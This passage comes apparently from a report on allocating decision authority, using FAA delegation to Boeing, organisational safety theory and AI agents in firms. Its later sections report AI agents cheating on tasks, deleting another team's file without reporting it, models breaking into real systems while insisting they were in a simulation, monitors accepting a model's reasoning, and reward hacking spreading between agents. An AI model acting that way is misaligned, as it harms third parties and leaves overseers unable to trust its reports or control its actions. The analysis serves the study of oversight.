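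The more specific failure was in deciding which work to delegate. The FAA meant to delegate familiar, low-risk work and keep whatever was new or critical to safety. It kept the safety documents for MCAS at first but delegated them later. Boeing also influenced how closely its own work was checked, because it hadn't classified MCAS as critical to safety, and that classification would have drawn more of the FAA's attention.

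In December 2020, Congress made it illegal to interfere with employees who act for the FAA, for example by putting undue pressure on them or giving them conflicting work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. AVweb's *Congress Passes "Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act"* reports that supervisors who do so can face civil penalties. The FAA also had to appoint safety advisers to keep in touch with these employees. An earlier law had directed the FAA to "delegate fully" certain functions to manufacturers, and Congress deleted those words, as the legal notes on CustomsMobile show.

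Manufacturers must now survey these employees anonymously every year about pressure, investigate reports of interference and give them a direct line to the FAA, according to Aviation Week's *New Protections In Place For FAA Designees*. A direct line addresses the four cases above better than a penalty does, because in those cases the information mostly stopped inside Boeing without anyone making a threat. But Boeing still pays the employees and decides on their careers, so they are less independent than the authority the Columbia board proposed.

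In 2026 Boeing regained one of the powers it had lost after the crashes. The FAA had stopped it from issuing airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and for new 787s in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and FAA inspectors took turns issuing some of these certificates. *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the FAA compared eight months of results from both groups, found them similar, and let Boeing issue all the certificates for both models from 20 July 2026.

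Taking turns was a sensible way to test a delegate, and the boiler maker could try it before letting a new inspector work alone. But the inspectors knew the FAA was comparing them, so the results may be a poor guide to what they would do under pressure with nobody watching. The certificates also concern whether each aircraft leaves the factory in a safe condition, whereas the fault in MCAS was in its design. Boeing's success at inspecting finished aircraft is therefore weak evidence about how much design approval the FAA should delegate.

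Design approval took much longer. The FAA approved the MAX 10, the largest version, only in October 2026, after thousands of hours of test flights, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). Ryan's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (2026) reports that the approval also triggered new safety requirements for the other MAX aircraft.

### Can authority be central and local at once?

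The boiler maker can centralise approval and distribute the right to stop because the two rarely conflict. The office can spend three weeks reviewing a drawing without slowing a technician who needs to stop a test within a second. It's harder to divide authority when a dangerous process is already running and people have minutes to work out what has gone wrong.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some organisations need both local discretion and central control, but cannot fully have both. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, so the operators on the spot need freedom to investigate and improvise. In a tightly coupled system, there is little slack and one failure quickly leads to another. People have to follow central, rehearsed instructions, because one person's improvisation could upset everyone else's work. A nuclear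 power station is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow concluded that serious accidents in such systems are rare but inevitable, and that society should give up nuclear power.

Perrow's main example was the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, while a light in the control room suggested that it had closed. The operators had learned to avoid overfilling the system, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. Their training was wrong for this situation, but the misleading instruments also made it hard to improvise.

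Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts (1987), researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, thought that some organisations had managed to combine central and distributed authority. They spent time on US aircraft carriers, where crews land jets on a crowded deck among fuel and weapons. In quiet periods, most decisions followed rank. When flying was intense, senior officers deferred to whoever knew most about the problem, however junior. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had to halt flying if they saw a danger, and they faced no punishment for being wrong.

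La Porte and Paula Consolini (1991) described similar shifts in air traffic control. In emergencies, people moved to a third arrangement, with roles assigned and practised beforehand. Authority could therefore shift between central and local. The psychologist Karl Weick (1987) explained why local decisions didn't conflict. An organisation can distribute decisions once it has centralised assumptions through training and shared stories, because people who share those assumptions tend to make the choice their superiors would have made.

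The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both views on the US nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The military had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful, so the Berkeley researchers' account should have fitted it well, but Sagan found a series of near-disasters. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard in Minnesota saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing a fence and raised the alarm. Faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm at a base in Wisconsin, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them before take-off. A system meant to improve security had created a danger, as Perrow's theory predicts.

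La Porte replied in 1994 that the Berkeley group had described how some organisations did much better than anyone expected, and had never claimed that good organisation could prevent every accident. Sagan's evidence is compatible with this, since none of the near-disasters led to an accidental nuclear explosion. The dispute is hard to settle because both sides can count a near miss in their favour.

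The engineer Nancy Leveson and colleagues (2009) questioned whether the Berkeley examples met Perrow's conditions. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft well apart, which gives them time to correct mistakes and makes the system less tightly coupled. If that explains their record, other organisations should add slack before relying on flexible authority. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations with good records and Perrow concentrated on accidents, so neither could show how often a given way of dividing authority fails.

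The Columbia board drew on both theories. It wanted NASA to believe, as the Berkeley organisations did, that it could prevent accidents, but it also accepted Perrow's warning that extra safeguards add complexity. The board found that the shuttle programme had expert teams for problems the rules didn't cover. The team that studied the foam was capable, but its instructions were vague and it had little direct contact with the managers in charge of the flight. People close to the problem knew of the danger, but NASA never gave them the authority to act on it.

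Perrow's argument seems strongest where work is fast, hard to understand and dangerous to stop. Few of the boiler maker's decisions are like that. Its engineers can also avoid the problem by designing the cut-off to shut the burner down without anyone having to diagnose the fault first.

### Do people use the right to stop?

At Toyota's car factories, a worker who notices a problem pulls a cord above the production line. A team leader comes to help, and the line stops only if they haven't solved the problem by the time the car reaches the end of that work area. Most pulls therefore cause almost no delay, which makes it easier for managers to welcome them.

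Other companies installed the same cord with different results. In *The triumph of lean production* (2007), the BBC journalist Steve Schifferes reported that workers pulled it about 2,000 times a week at Toyota's Kentucky factory and about twice a week at a new Ford truck factory in Michigan. He attributed the difference to a long history of mistrust between Ford's workers and managers. A comparison of two factories can't prove this, and the factories may have used the cord for different things, but Ford's workers probably didn't have a thousand times fewer problems.

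People can also fail to use the right because they don't realise they need it. On 20 April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon oil rig tested whether the cement at the bottom of a well was holding back the oil and gas. Pressure in the drill pipe should have stayed at zero, but it kept rising and reached about 1,400 pounds per square inch. The crew accepted a mistaken explanation, got a reading of zero from a different pipe and decided the well had passed. The well blew out that evening, killing 11 people.

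Everyone on the rig had the authority to stop the work. But the crew believed that the test had gone well, so the right to stop in case of danger didn't help. Requiring someone on shore to review the readings and give approval before the crew went on might have helped. No regulation specified how to run or interpret the test. The US rules on stopping offshore work date from 2013, and they still depend on someone recognising an imminent danger.

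NASA told the Columbia board that any employee could stop an operation at "the mere glimmer of a problem". The board concluded that this "did not reflect reality". Engineers worried about the foam emailed one another, but their emails didn't reach the managers running the mission. People who called a halt for safety reasons were sometimes ignored. After working hours, some engineers simulated a landing with damaged tyres, which suggested to the board that they were reluctant to raise the matter officially.

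How managers react when someone stops the work probably affects whether people use the right more than the policy's wording does. When a sailor on the US carrier Carl Vinson reported losing a tool on deck, the ship sent its airborne planes to land bases until someone found it, because a jet engine could have sucked it in. The next day, the ship commended the sailor in a ceremony. The boiler maker could publicly thank people for false alarms and count how often each team stops work. A team that never stops work may be very careful, but its manager should find out whether people are afraid to stop it.

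### What do safety bodies accept from AI?

AI can be part of a product, such as software that helps a pilot recognise a runway, or it can do some of the engineers' work on the product. Regulators have written more about AI as part of a product. In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for AI in aviation, with comments open until February 2026. They cover AI that assists a person or works in a team with one. EASA left more autonomous systems for later.

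The existing rules on tools matter more for AI that does engineers' work. Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification if it removes, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. EASA refers developers to the same rule. An engineer can therefore have an AI model draft flight software if people then check the code as thoroughly as they would a colleague's.

DO-178C also allows a tool to make an independent check in place of a person. If nobody verifies its output, the developer has to qualify it by showing that it reliably does what its specification requires. That's feasible for a program that measures how much of the code the tests have run, but much harder for a language model, which may give different answers to the same question. Under this rule, it's fairly easy to use AI for drafting but hard to use it as the only checker.

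Industrial standards also call for caution with AI. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults in running systems at SIL 2 and above. A technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), distinguishes AI that makes decisions inside a safety system from AI that only helps to develop one. It also classifies AI by whether engineers can show that it is safe with existing standards, with additional methods, or not at all. At the boiler maker, a model that decides when the burner shuts down would need far more evidence than one that helps an engineer search old fault reports.

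A 2024 joint paper by the nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States takes a similar approach, considering both how autonomous an AI system is and how serious its failure would be. In July 2025 the Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, announced that it would use Microsoft's AI to compile the engineering and safety reports that applicants need for a nuclear licence. People correct and confirm the documents, and engineers do the safety analysis.

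Hazard analysis lies between drafting and checking, because the engineer wants the model to find dangers that people have missed. Qi and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to analyse hazards in an automatic emergency brake and an electricity management system. Its results were too unreliable without human help, but with careful guidance it could do better than human experts. Models have improved greatly since then. An extra suggestion only takes up an engineer's time, like a false alarm on the production line, but a missed hazard is dangerous if the engineer assumes that the model's list is complete.

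None of these rules and proposals gives the final safety approval to an AI system. The boiler maker could have an agent draft the hazard analysis for a new trip temperature and compare it with fault reports from customers' homes. The safety engineer would then correct and sign the analysis, and the office outside the project would decide whether to approve the new temperature. But if the office read only a summary by the same model, it might miss the same hazard as the engineer, even with a separate budget. The office should list the hazards itself before reading the agent's analysis, and run its own test on the burner.

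## What changes when the decision maker is an AI agent?

None of the safety rules lets an AI system give the final approval for a new cut-off, but companies already have agents that settle refunds and post entries in the accounts. The usual reasons for giving an employee discretion may not apply to an agent. As holders of the right to approve a refund at the boiler maker, the two compare like this:

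| | Representative | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Hears the customer and remembers past cases, but has time to read few records | Can read every record, but misses what nobody recorded |
| Motives | Pay, promotion, conscience and fear of dismissal | Whatever training and instructions have produced |
| Cost of a bad decision | Falls on the firm, though the representative may lose their job | Falls on the firm, which may have a claim against the supplier |
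| Fit with other desks | Differs from person to person | Same model and instructions everywhere |
| Mistakes | Often different from colleagues' | Often the same in every similar case |
| Track record | Builds up over years | May stop being a guide when the developer changes the model |

### What nobody wrote down

Jensen and Meckling count the recipient's time as part of the cost of passing on knowledge, and an AI agent's reading time costs very little. Suppose a representative whose time costs €30 an hour needs 15 minutes to read the file on a household's repairs, calls and payments. Reading it costs €7.50, which is too much to spend on deciding a €20 refund, so the representative relies on what the customer says. An agent could read the file for a few cents. The gain is probably largest in small decisions like this one, which people often make without looking at the records.

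An AI agent at head office can easily read the same files as the front desk, which weakens one argument for deciding at the front desk. But the agent can't use facts that nobody recorded. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, give the examples of a driver who can cope with unusual roadworks and a hiring manager who notices something about an applicant that isn't on the CV. At the boiler maker, a purchasing clerk may know from a phone call that the pump supplier is in financial trouble, and hold back an advance payment that looks fine in the files.

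Programmers often have to give coding agents information they lack. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 user interruptions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. That category includes both missing knowledge and mistakes, so it doesn't show how often the agent lacked a fact that only the user had.

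A firm can ask its staff to record more, but people may refuse to put some things in writing, such as a suspicion that a regular customer falsely reports missed appointments.

### No wages to lose

Some familiar agency costs disappear when the decision maker is an AI agent. It earns no commission, unlike the car dealers who raised borrowers' interest rates, and it has no relatives whose companies it might favour. Athey and colleagues say that an AI system has no effort costs once built, and that developers can program it not to be risk averse. A firm therefore doesn't have to pay it to work hard or take sensible risks.

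The firm also loses its usual ways of influencing a delegate. A payments clerk who steals risks losing their salary, reputation and freedom. An AI agent has no salary to cut, and switching off a bad agent doesn't deter the next one. The company that develops the agent still has a financial incentive to prevent bad behaviour, because customers can switch to a rival.

An agent's behaviour depends heavily on its training. Developers use reinforcement learning, in which a program or another model scores the agent's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If a shortcut fools the scorer, training may strengthen the shortcut, which researchers call reward hacking. Similarly, a firm that pays salespeople for each signed contract can end up with many bad contracts. With an agent, however, the distortion arises at the developer, before the company using the agent has given it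 any instructions.

### How often do agents cheat?

The rate depends enormously on the model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, and the score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports results that include these:

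| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent had to free space in file storage that several software teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. An office worker could do the same in a shared folder.

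The exact order of the models is uncertain because Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario only five times. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, is 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too wide to be due to chance. Gray Swan also sells private tests to AI developers, although Faisal reports that it pays for the public ones itself.

Two models from the same developer can also differ a lot. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, about an eighth of the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash. If a firm lets its supplier swap models, its agency cost may therefore rise or fall suddenly. A finance manager can reasonably raise the limit for a clerk who has handled payments honestly for five years, but an agent's good record is much weaker evidence once a different model is doing the work.

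These percentages are a poor forecast of how often an agent would cheat on refunds. Gray Swan built the scenarios to measure cheating, so they probably offer tempting shortcuts more often than normal work does. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found different rates, from 0% to 13.9%, when it gave 13 models tasks that allowed shortcuts such as skipping a check.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints from users about AI agents, which an AI model sorted into overlapping categories. The model labelled 43% as overeagerness, 17% as destructive actions and 6% as reward hacking. It rated about 79% as causing little or no harm, and 3.4% as severe. The complaints can't show how common such behaviour is, because nobody has verified them and people seldom post about an agent that did its job. But they suggest that an office should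 worry at least as much about agents that do more than anyone asked as about agents that fake their results.

### Real systems that agents took for simulations

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. In each test, the model had to retrieve a secret from an invented target. The model was told there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

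Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic then reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

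Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it was part of the exercise because the company's systems were within reach and its name matched the invented target's. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

Anthropic identifies biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuing the task as the faults in these episodes. Biased reasoning here means that a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. In a simulated version of Mythos 5's test, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models always stated first that they were in a simulation, and this time they were right, so 30% may overstate how often they would harm real systems.

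Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The company has an interest in saying so, but the argument is reasonable. An agent that matches invoices has no reason to upload malicious software. The models also never pursued a goal beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they had done. These incidents are therefore poor evidence that an office agent would steal.

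The biased reasoning could still matter in an office. Suppose the boiler maker tests a payment agent on a copy of its payment system, and someone mistakenly connects the copy to the bank. A clerk who saw suppliers thanking the firm for unexpected money would probably ring the finance manager. An agent with Mythos 5's fault might treat the messages as part of the test and keep paying. The firm can reduce this risk by giving the test system no access to the bank and by listing the accounts the agent may use. None of the instructions in Anthropic's four incidents specified which systems were part of the exercise.

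*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that cheating on small tasks signals trouble where the stakes are higher. Research that Anthropic published in August 2026 gives this some support, since models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved more seriously, according to Faisal. A high cheating rate is therefore a good reason to withhold authority over payments, but a low rate is a weaker reason to grant it, because Anthropic's own tests before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour as serious as Mythos 5's.

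### One model at every desk

When 40 representatives decide refunds, the boiler maker ends up with 40 slightly different policies. If one agent takes over all 40 desks, each refund still depends on what that customer says, but whoever writes the agent's instructions influences every decision. The right to decide refunds is then distributed, in the sense that nobody refers cases upwards, but also centralised, because one office controls how every desk decides. This arrangement doesn't fit at any single point on Jensen and Meckling's line from the chief executive down to the front desk.

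Two copies of an agent with the same instructions avoid some of the conflict in Alonso and colleagues' model, where the Italian and Dutch managers exaggerate to sway a shared decision in their favour. The copies have less reason to exaggerate, so they could pass on what they know about each country and agree on schedules that suit both. The conflict may return if each manager instructs their copy to get the best result for their own country.

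Customers would also gain less by calling back until someone agrees. However, AI agents treat customers only roughly alike, as the inconsistent results in τ-bench suggest.

Firms have a financial incentive to use the same agent widely. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) includes in an agent's cost a fixed sum for development or training, which the firm spreads over every use. Suppose a refund agent costs the boiler maker €60,000 a year to set up, plus €0.20 for each decision. At 24,000 refunds a year, each decision costs €2.70. If the same agent also handles bookings and billing questions, bringing the total to 100,000 decisions a year, each costs €0.80.

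Banerjee and colleagues add a penalty for the risk that an agent proves unreliable, breaks a rule or damages the firm's reputation. Without other constraints, their model gives each task entirely to whichever person or agent costs least after that penalty. The model takes the size of these risks as given, but a firm that puts the same agent on every desk needs to ask whether the risk grows as it uses the agent more widely, because a single fault could then affect all its customers at once.

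### The same mistake 2,000 times

A correlated error is the same mistake made in many cases at once because one model or rule decides them all. Suppose the boiler maker changes its refund rules, and anyone who reads the new version has a 5% chance of misunderstanding it. If 40 representatives read it independently, about two will get it wrong, and there is roughly a 99% chance that no more than five will. If each representative handles 50 refunds a month, those two would mishandle about 100. An agent that handles all 2,000 refunds and has the same 5% chance of misreading the rules would also mishandle 100 a month on average, but it has a 95% chance of mishandling none and a 5% chance of mishandling all of them.

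At €90 each, 2,000 wrong refunds would cost €180,000. A firm can survive many small errors more easily than one large one, so an agent that matches human representatives' average accuracy shouldn't get the same discretion on that basis alone. Customers can also make the problem worse by sharing a phrase that fools the agent online, because it will tend to work wherever the agent handles refunds, while a story that persuades one representative may fail with the next.

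Repetition does make an error easier to find and correct. If the agent wrongly refunds one case in 100, always for the same reason, a random check of 300 cases has about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong refund. Correcting the instructions then fixes the fault everywhere, whereas retraining one representative doesn't change how the other 39 decide. The reviewer still has to recognise the mistake, and the agent may have paid thousands of refunds before the check.

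A second approval protects a firm less when the two approvers tend to make the same errors. In Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy, each screener alone accepted 30% of bad proposals, but only 9% got past both because the screeners erred independently. If their errors on bad proposals have a correlation of *ρ*, the share that gets through is 0.3² + *ρ* × 0.3 × 0.7. With a correlation of 0.8, that is about 26%, close to the 30% that one screener would accept.

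Buying the second agent from another company may not restore independence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers later became known. It measured each error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the models' errors. These correlations exaggerate how far the models share faults. If three sensible forecasters each give an event a 10% chance and it happens, all three are wrong by the same amount, even if they reasoned separately. The models tested were also older ones.

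More direct evidence comes from AI systems that mark work against written criteria. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised models for this task. The language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by one specialised model, Jev, even when told to watch for its known tendency to read the criteria too literally. This may be because human markers follow conventions that the criteria don't mention, which a second model would miss for the same reason as the first. An invoice agent and its AI checker could likewise both overlook something that everyone in the purchasing office knows but nobody has written down.

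A checker can also adopt an error made by the agent it is checking. Anthropic tested some of its monitors on the records of the three incidents it had analysed in depth. The monitors that read the models' reasoning after the event missed Mythos 5's attack because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

Cheating can spread between agents too. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six advanced models. The agents could see a record of their teammates' work. When that record was empty and the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated. Among agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". Agents that had seen an accepted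 cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem with an empty record (70%, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing).

Vaid changed only the label in some experiments, so this is good evidence that what an agent sees affects what it does. The high rates may partly reflect the instructions, which some models could have read as permission to do whatever passed. Suppose the boiler maker's agents share a log of closed complaints, and one agent closes its cases without answering the customer. The firm should catch that agent and also remove those cases from the log before other agents read them.

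### Why leave the decision with a less accurate person?

Athey and colleagues show why letting an AI agent decide can be a mistake, even when it is more accurate than a representative, if the firm still needs the representative to think.

They adapt Aghion and Tirole's model by replacing the boss's investigation with an AI. The AI finds the firm's best option, worth *B*, with probability *E*. The worker finds their own favourite, worth *αB* to the firm, with probability *e*, which depends on effort. Whoever has the right to decide uses their own finding if they have one, and otherwise accepts the other's. The firm can therefore expect

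- *eαB* + (1 − *e*)*EB* if the worker decides
- *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* if the AI decides.

If the worker made the same effort whether the worker or the AI decided, the firm would always do at least as well by letting the AI decide. But a worker whose findings count only when the AI has failed has less reason to look for information. Athey and colleagues call this the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel".

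Suppose the boiler maker wants to find the best way to make up for a missed visit. The firm's best remedy is worth 100 to it and the representative's favourite is worth 95. The representative gets half as much satisfaction from the firm's choice as from their own. With the simplest effort costs that Athey and colleagues use, the results are:

| AI finds the best remedy | Representative finds a remedy if they decide | Value to the firm | Representative finds a remedy if the AI decides | Value to the firm |
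|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 84 | 50% | 74 |
| 70% | 65% | 86 | 30% | 79 |
| 90% | 55% | 93 | 10% | 91 |
| 98% | 51% | 96 | 2% | 98 |

In the second row, the AI succeeds more often than the representative and picks a better remedy, but the firm still does better if the representative decides. Giving the AI the right to decide would raise the share of cases that nobody solves from about 10% to 21%, because the representative would put in less effort. If the representative found a remedy 65% of the time regardless of who decided, the firm would get about 89 by letting the AI decide, and that would be the better choice. Once the AI succeeds in more than about 94% of cases, the firm should let it decide, because the representative can add little.

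The model also implies that a firm might prefer a worse AI. The firm could choose a less reliable one so that workers don't depend on it, or one that recommends things workers dislike so that they try harder to find an alternative. Athey and colleagues call the second kind "antagonistic AI".

A manager should be wary of following that advice. In the example, the firm would do better with no AI than with one that succeeds 70% of the time, because without AI the representative would solve every case and the firm would get 95. Few real people would solve every case. The model also leaves out the value of the time that workers save, which they could spend on other customers. The support workers whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied solved more problems an hour when they had AI suggestions.

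The example also assumes that the AI picks the firm's best option whenever it finds that option. An agent that sometimes fakes its results is worth less than its apparent success rate suggests, and a representative who has stopped looking won't notice. Little research tests any of this in real workplaces. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) reviewed 120 papers on designing work around people and technology, and only 14 dealt directly with who has the authority to decide.

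### How much authority do agents have in practice?

By early 2026, agents mostly did work that someone could undo. Anthropic's February 2026 study sampled 998,481 "tool calls" by agents that its customers had built. A tool call is a single action, such as running a program or looking up an order. An AI model, Claude, classified each one:

| Feature of the tool call | Share |
|---|---|
| Part of software engineering | Nearly 50% |
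| The agent appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions | 80% |
| A person appeared to be involved in some way | 73% |
| The action appeared irreversible | 0.8% |

Customer service, finance and sales each accounted for no more than a few percent. The concentration in software makes economic sense because decisions there are easy to reverse, since a team can test code and restore the old version. It also means that the averages provide little information about agents in a finance office.

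People appeared to be involved in 87% of agents' tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Checking every step of a long task takes a lot of time, so firms may give agents the most freedom on the work that is hardest to check.

The 73% is an upper limit, because Claude sometimes reported a person's involvement where there was none. Anthropic also could not see whether someone checked the result later, or whether an action was real or part of a test. The data cover one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026.

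Counting tool calls also understates how often an agent makes a decision it can't reverse. If the boiler maker's agent looks up 12 records and then sends a refund in each case, only one of every 13 actions (8%) is irreversible, but every case includes an irreversible action. The share of tasks with an irreversible step could therefore be much larger than 0.8%.

Anthropic concludes that people give its models less autonomy than the models can handle. In Claude Code, the agent typically worked for about 45 seconds after a person's instruction before stopping. The longest 1 in 1,000 stretches of work lasted more than about 45 minutes in January 2026, up from 25 minutes three months earlier. Outside testers had estimated that one of the models could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is loose, because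 agents work faster than people and the testers' tasks had no real consequences. A 50% success rate would also be far too low for paying invoices, so people may be sensibly cautious in keeping the stretches short.

Some software teams have since let agents act with much less human involvement. Nine Microsoft engineers merged 1,211 changes in one day in October 2026, and a person was probably involved in far fewer than 73% of their agents' individual actions that day.

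## When is it worth having a person approve an agent's decision?

Approval costs money in every case, but it helps only when the agent has made a mistake and the reviewer notices. A firm can work out whether it is worthwhile from five quantities:

- *p*, the share of the agent's decisions that are wrong
- *d*, the share of those errors that the reviewer catches
- *L*, the loss from an error that nobody catches
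- *c*, the cost of the reviewer's time per case
- *w*, the cost of the delay per case.

Without review, the firm loses *pL* per case on average. With review, it loses *p*(1 − *d*)*L* to the errors that the reviewer misses, and also pays *c* + *w*. Review is therefore cheaper when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + *w*.

Suppose an agent at the invented boiler maker proposes supplier payments. It gets 3% wrong, and a wrong payment loses the whole amount. A clerk catches 70% of the errors, and each review costs €4 in time and delay. Review is then worth the cost for payments above about €190, which is 4 / (0.03 × 0.7). For the €18,000 pump invoice, review costs €4 and prevents an average loss of €378.

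If the clerk is tired and catches only 10% of errors, the break-even amount rises to about €1,333. Reviewing payments above that amount is still worth the cost, but it protects the firm very little. On a €2,000 payment, it cuts the average loss from €60 to €54. The finance director may feel safe because someone has approved every large payment, although nine in ten of the incorrect payments still go out.

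The 3% error rate is an average, and the firm can do better by calculating it separately for different groups of suppliers. If the agent gets 15% of new suppliers' invoices wrong but only 1% of regular suppliers', review is worthwhile above about €38 for new suppliers and €571 for regular ones. How easily a firm can pick out the doubtful cases may matter more than small differences in accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

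Reviewers can also reject good decisions, as the hiring managers did when they overruled a useful test. If the clerk wrongly holds up 2% of correct payments, and each delay costs €50 in late fees and apologies, review costs about €1 more per case and the break-even amount rises from €190 to about €237.

### Small errors that add up

A limit on each payment doesn't protect the firm against many small errors. Suppose the heating app breaks down one January, and an agent pays €40 in compensation to each affected household. It pays 2,000 claims a day and gets 3% of them wrong. Each payment is below the €190 limit, so nobody reviews it. If nobody notices the errors for five days, the firm loses 2,000 × 3% × €40 × 5 = €12,000.

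Reviewing every claim would be worse, because it would cost €8,000 a day to prevent €1,680 of losses. The firm has three cheaper options.

The agent should pay out about €80,000 a day, so the firm could set a daily limit of €100,000 and block any payments beyond it. That would stop an agent that started paying every household twice, but it wouldn't catch the 3%, which are already part of the normal total.

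Sampling can catch wrong payments. If a clerk checks 100 random payments a day, each day's sample has a 95% chance of including at least one error. A clerk who recognises 70% of errors has an 88% chance of finding at least one, but a clerk who recognises 10% has only a 26% chance.

An automatic halt stops the agent when a sample contains too many errors, without waiting for a manager to read a report. Suppose the firm halts payments whenever a day's sample contains three or more errors, and the clerk recognises every error. An agent with a 3% error rate would have an 82% chance of being halted within two days, after wasting at most €4,800. An agent with an acceptable error rate of 0.5% would trigger a false alarm about once in 70 days. A lower threshold would stop bad agents sooner but would also stop good ones more often.

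### How many errors do people catch?

The 70% in the first example is probably optimistic. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test with 1,053 paid testers, who used a coding agent that asked permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

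The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an ordinary programmer. Anthropic also used the result to justify replacing human approval with an automated check. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the fall during a session, since they were low from the start.

The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. People stopped only six of the 116 it missed, so requiring their approval as well would have raised the total to just under 90%. A cheap automated check can be worth running on every decision, but having a person then review the same request may add very little.

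People do better when they have time to study the work, though they still miss a lot. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each. A coding agent wrote the code, which in two of the tasks had a fault that the automatic checks missed. Participants knew that passing these checks didn't guarantee correct code. They fixed 28% of the hidden faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. The rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task.

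Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught a fault. They rated it at four or five out of five in 79% of the cases where they missed one. Time spent was a better guide. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the faults and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no clear difference. The boiler maker should therefore choose a reviewer who knows invoices well over one who has used many agents.

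Seeing an agent fail seems to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants caught half of the hidden faults when the agent's previous task had visibly failed. When the agent completed one task correctly between the visible failure and the hidden fault, they caught only one of 11. This sample is tiny, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person working with a team of agents on real experiments detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the agents' errors in three runs. The agents corrected many of their own mistakes, so the person might have caught more alone. The person also noticed different things, such as results that made no physical sense, while the agents traced problems through code and logs.

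Using these rates in the payment example, with the same 3% error rate and €4 review cost, gives very different limits:

| Reviewers | Errors caught | Review pays above |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk in the first example | 70% | €190 |
| Programmers, second round | 51% | €259 |
| Programmers, first round | 28% | €480 |
| Scientist in the X-ray experiments | 12–26% | €1,111–€513 |
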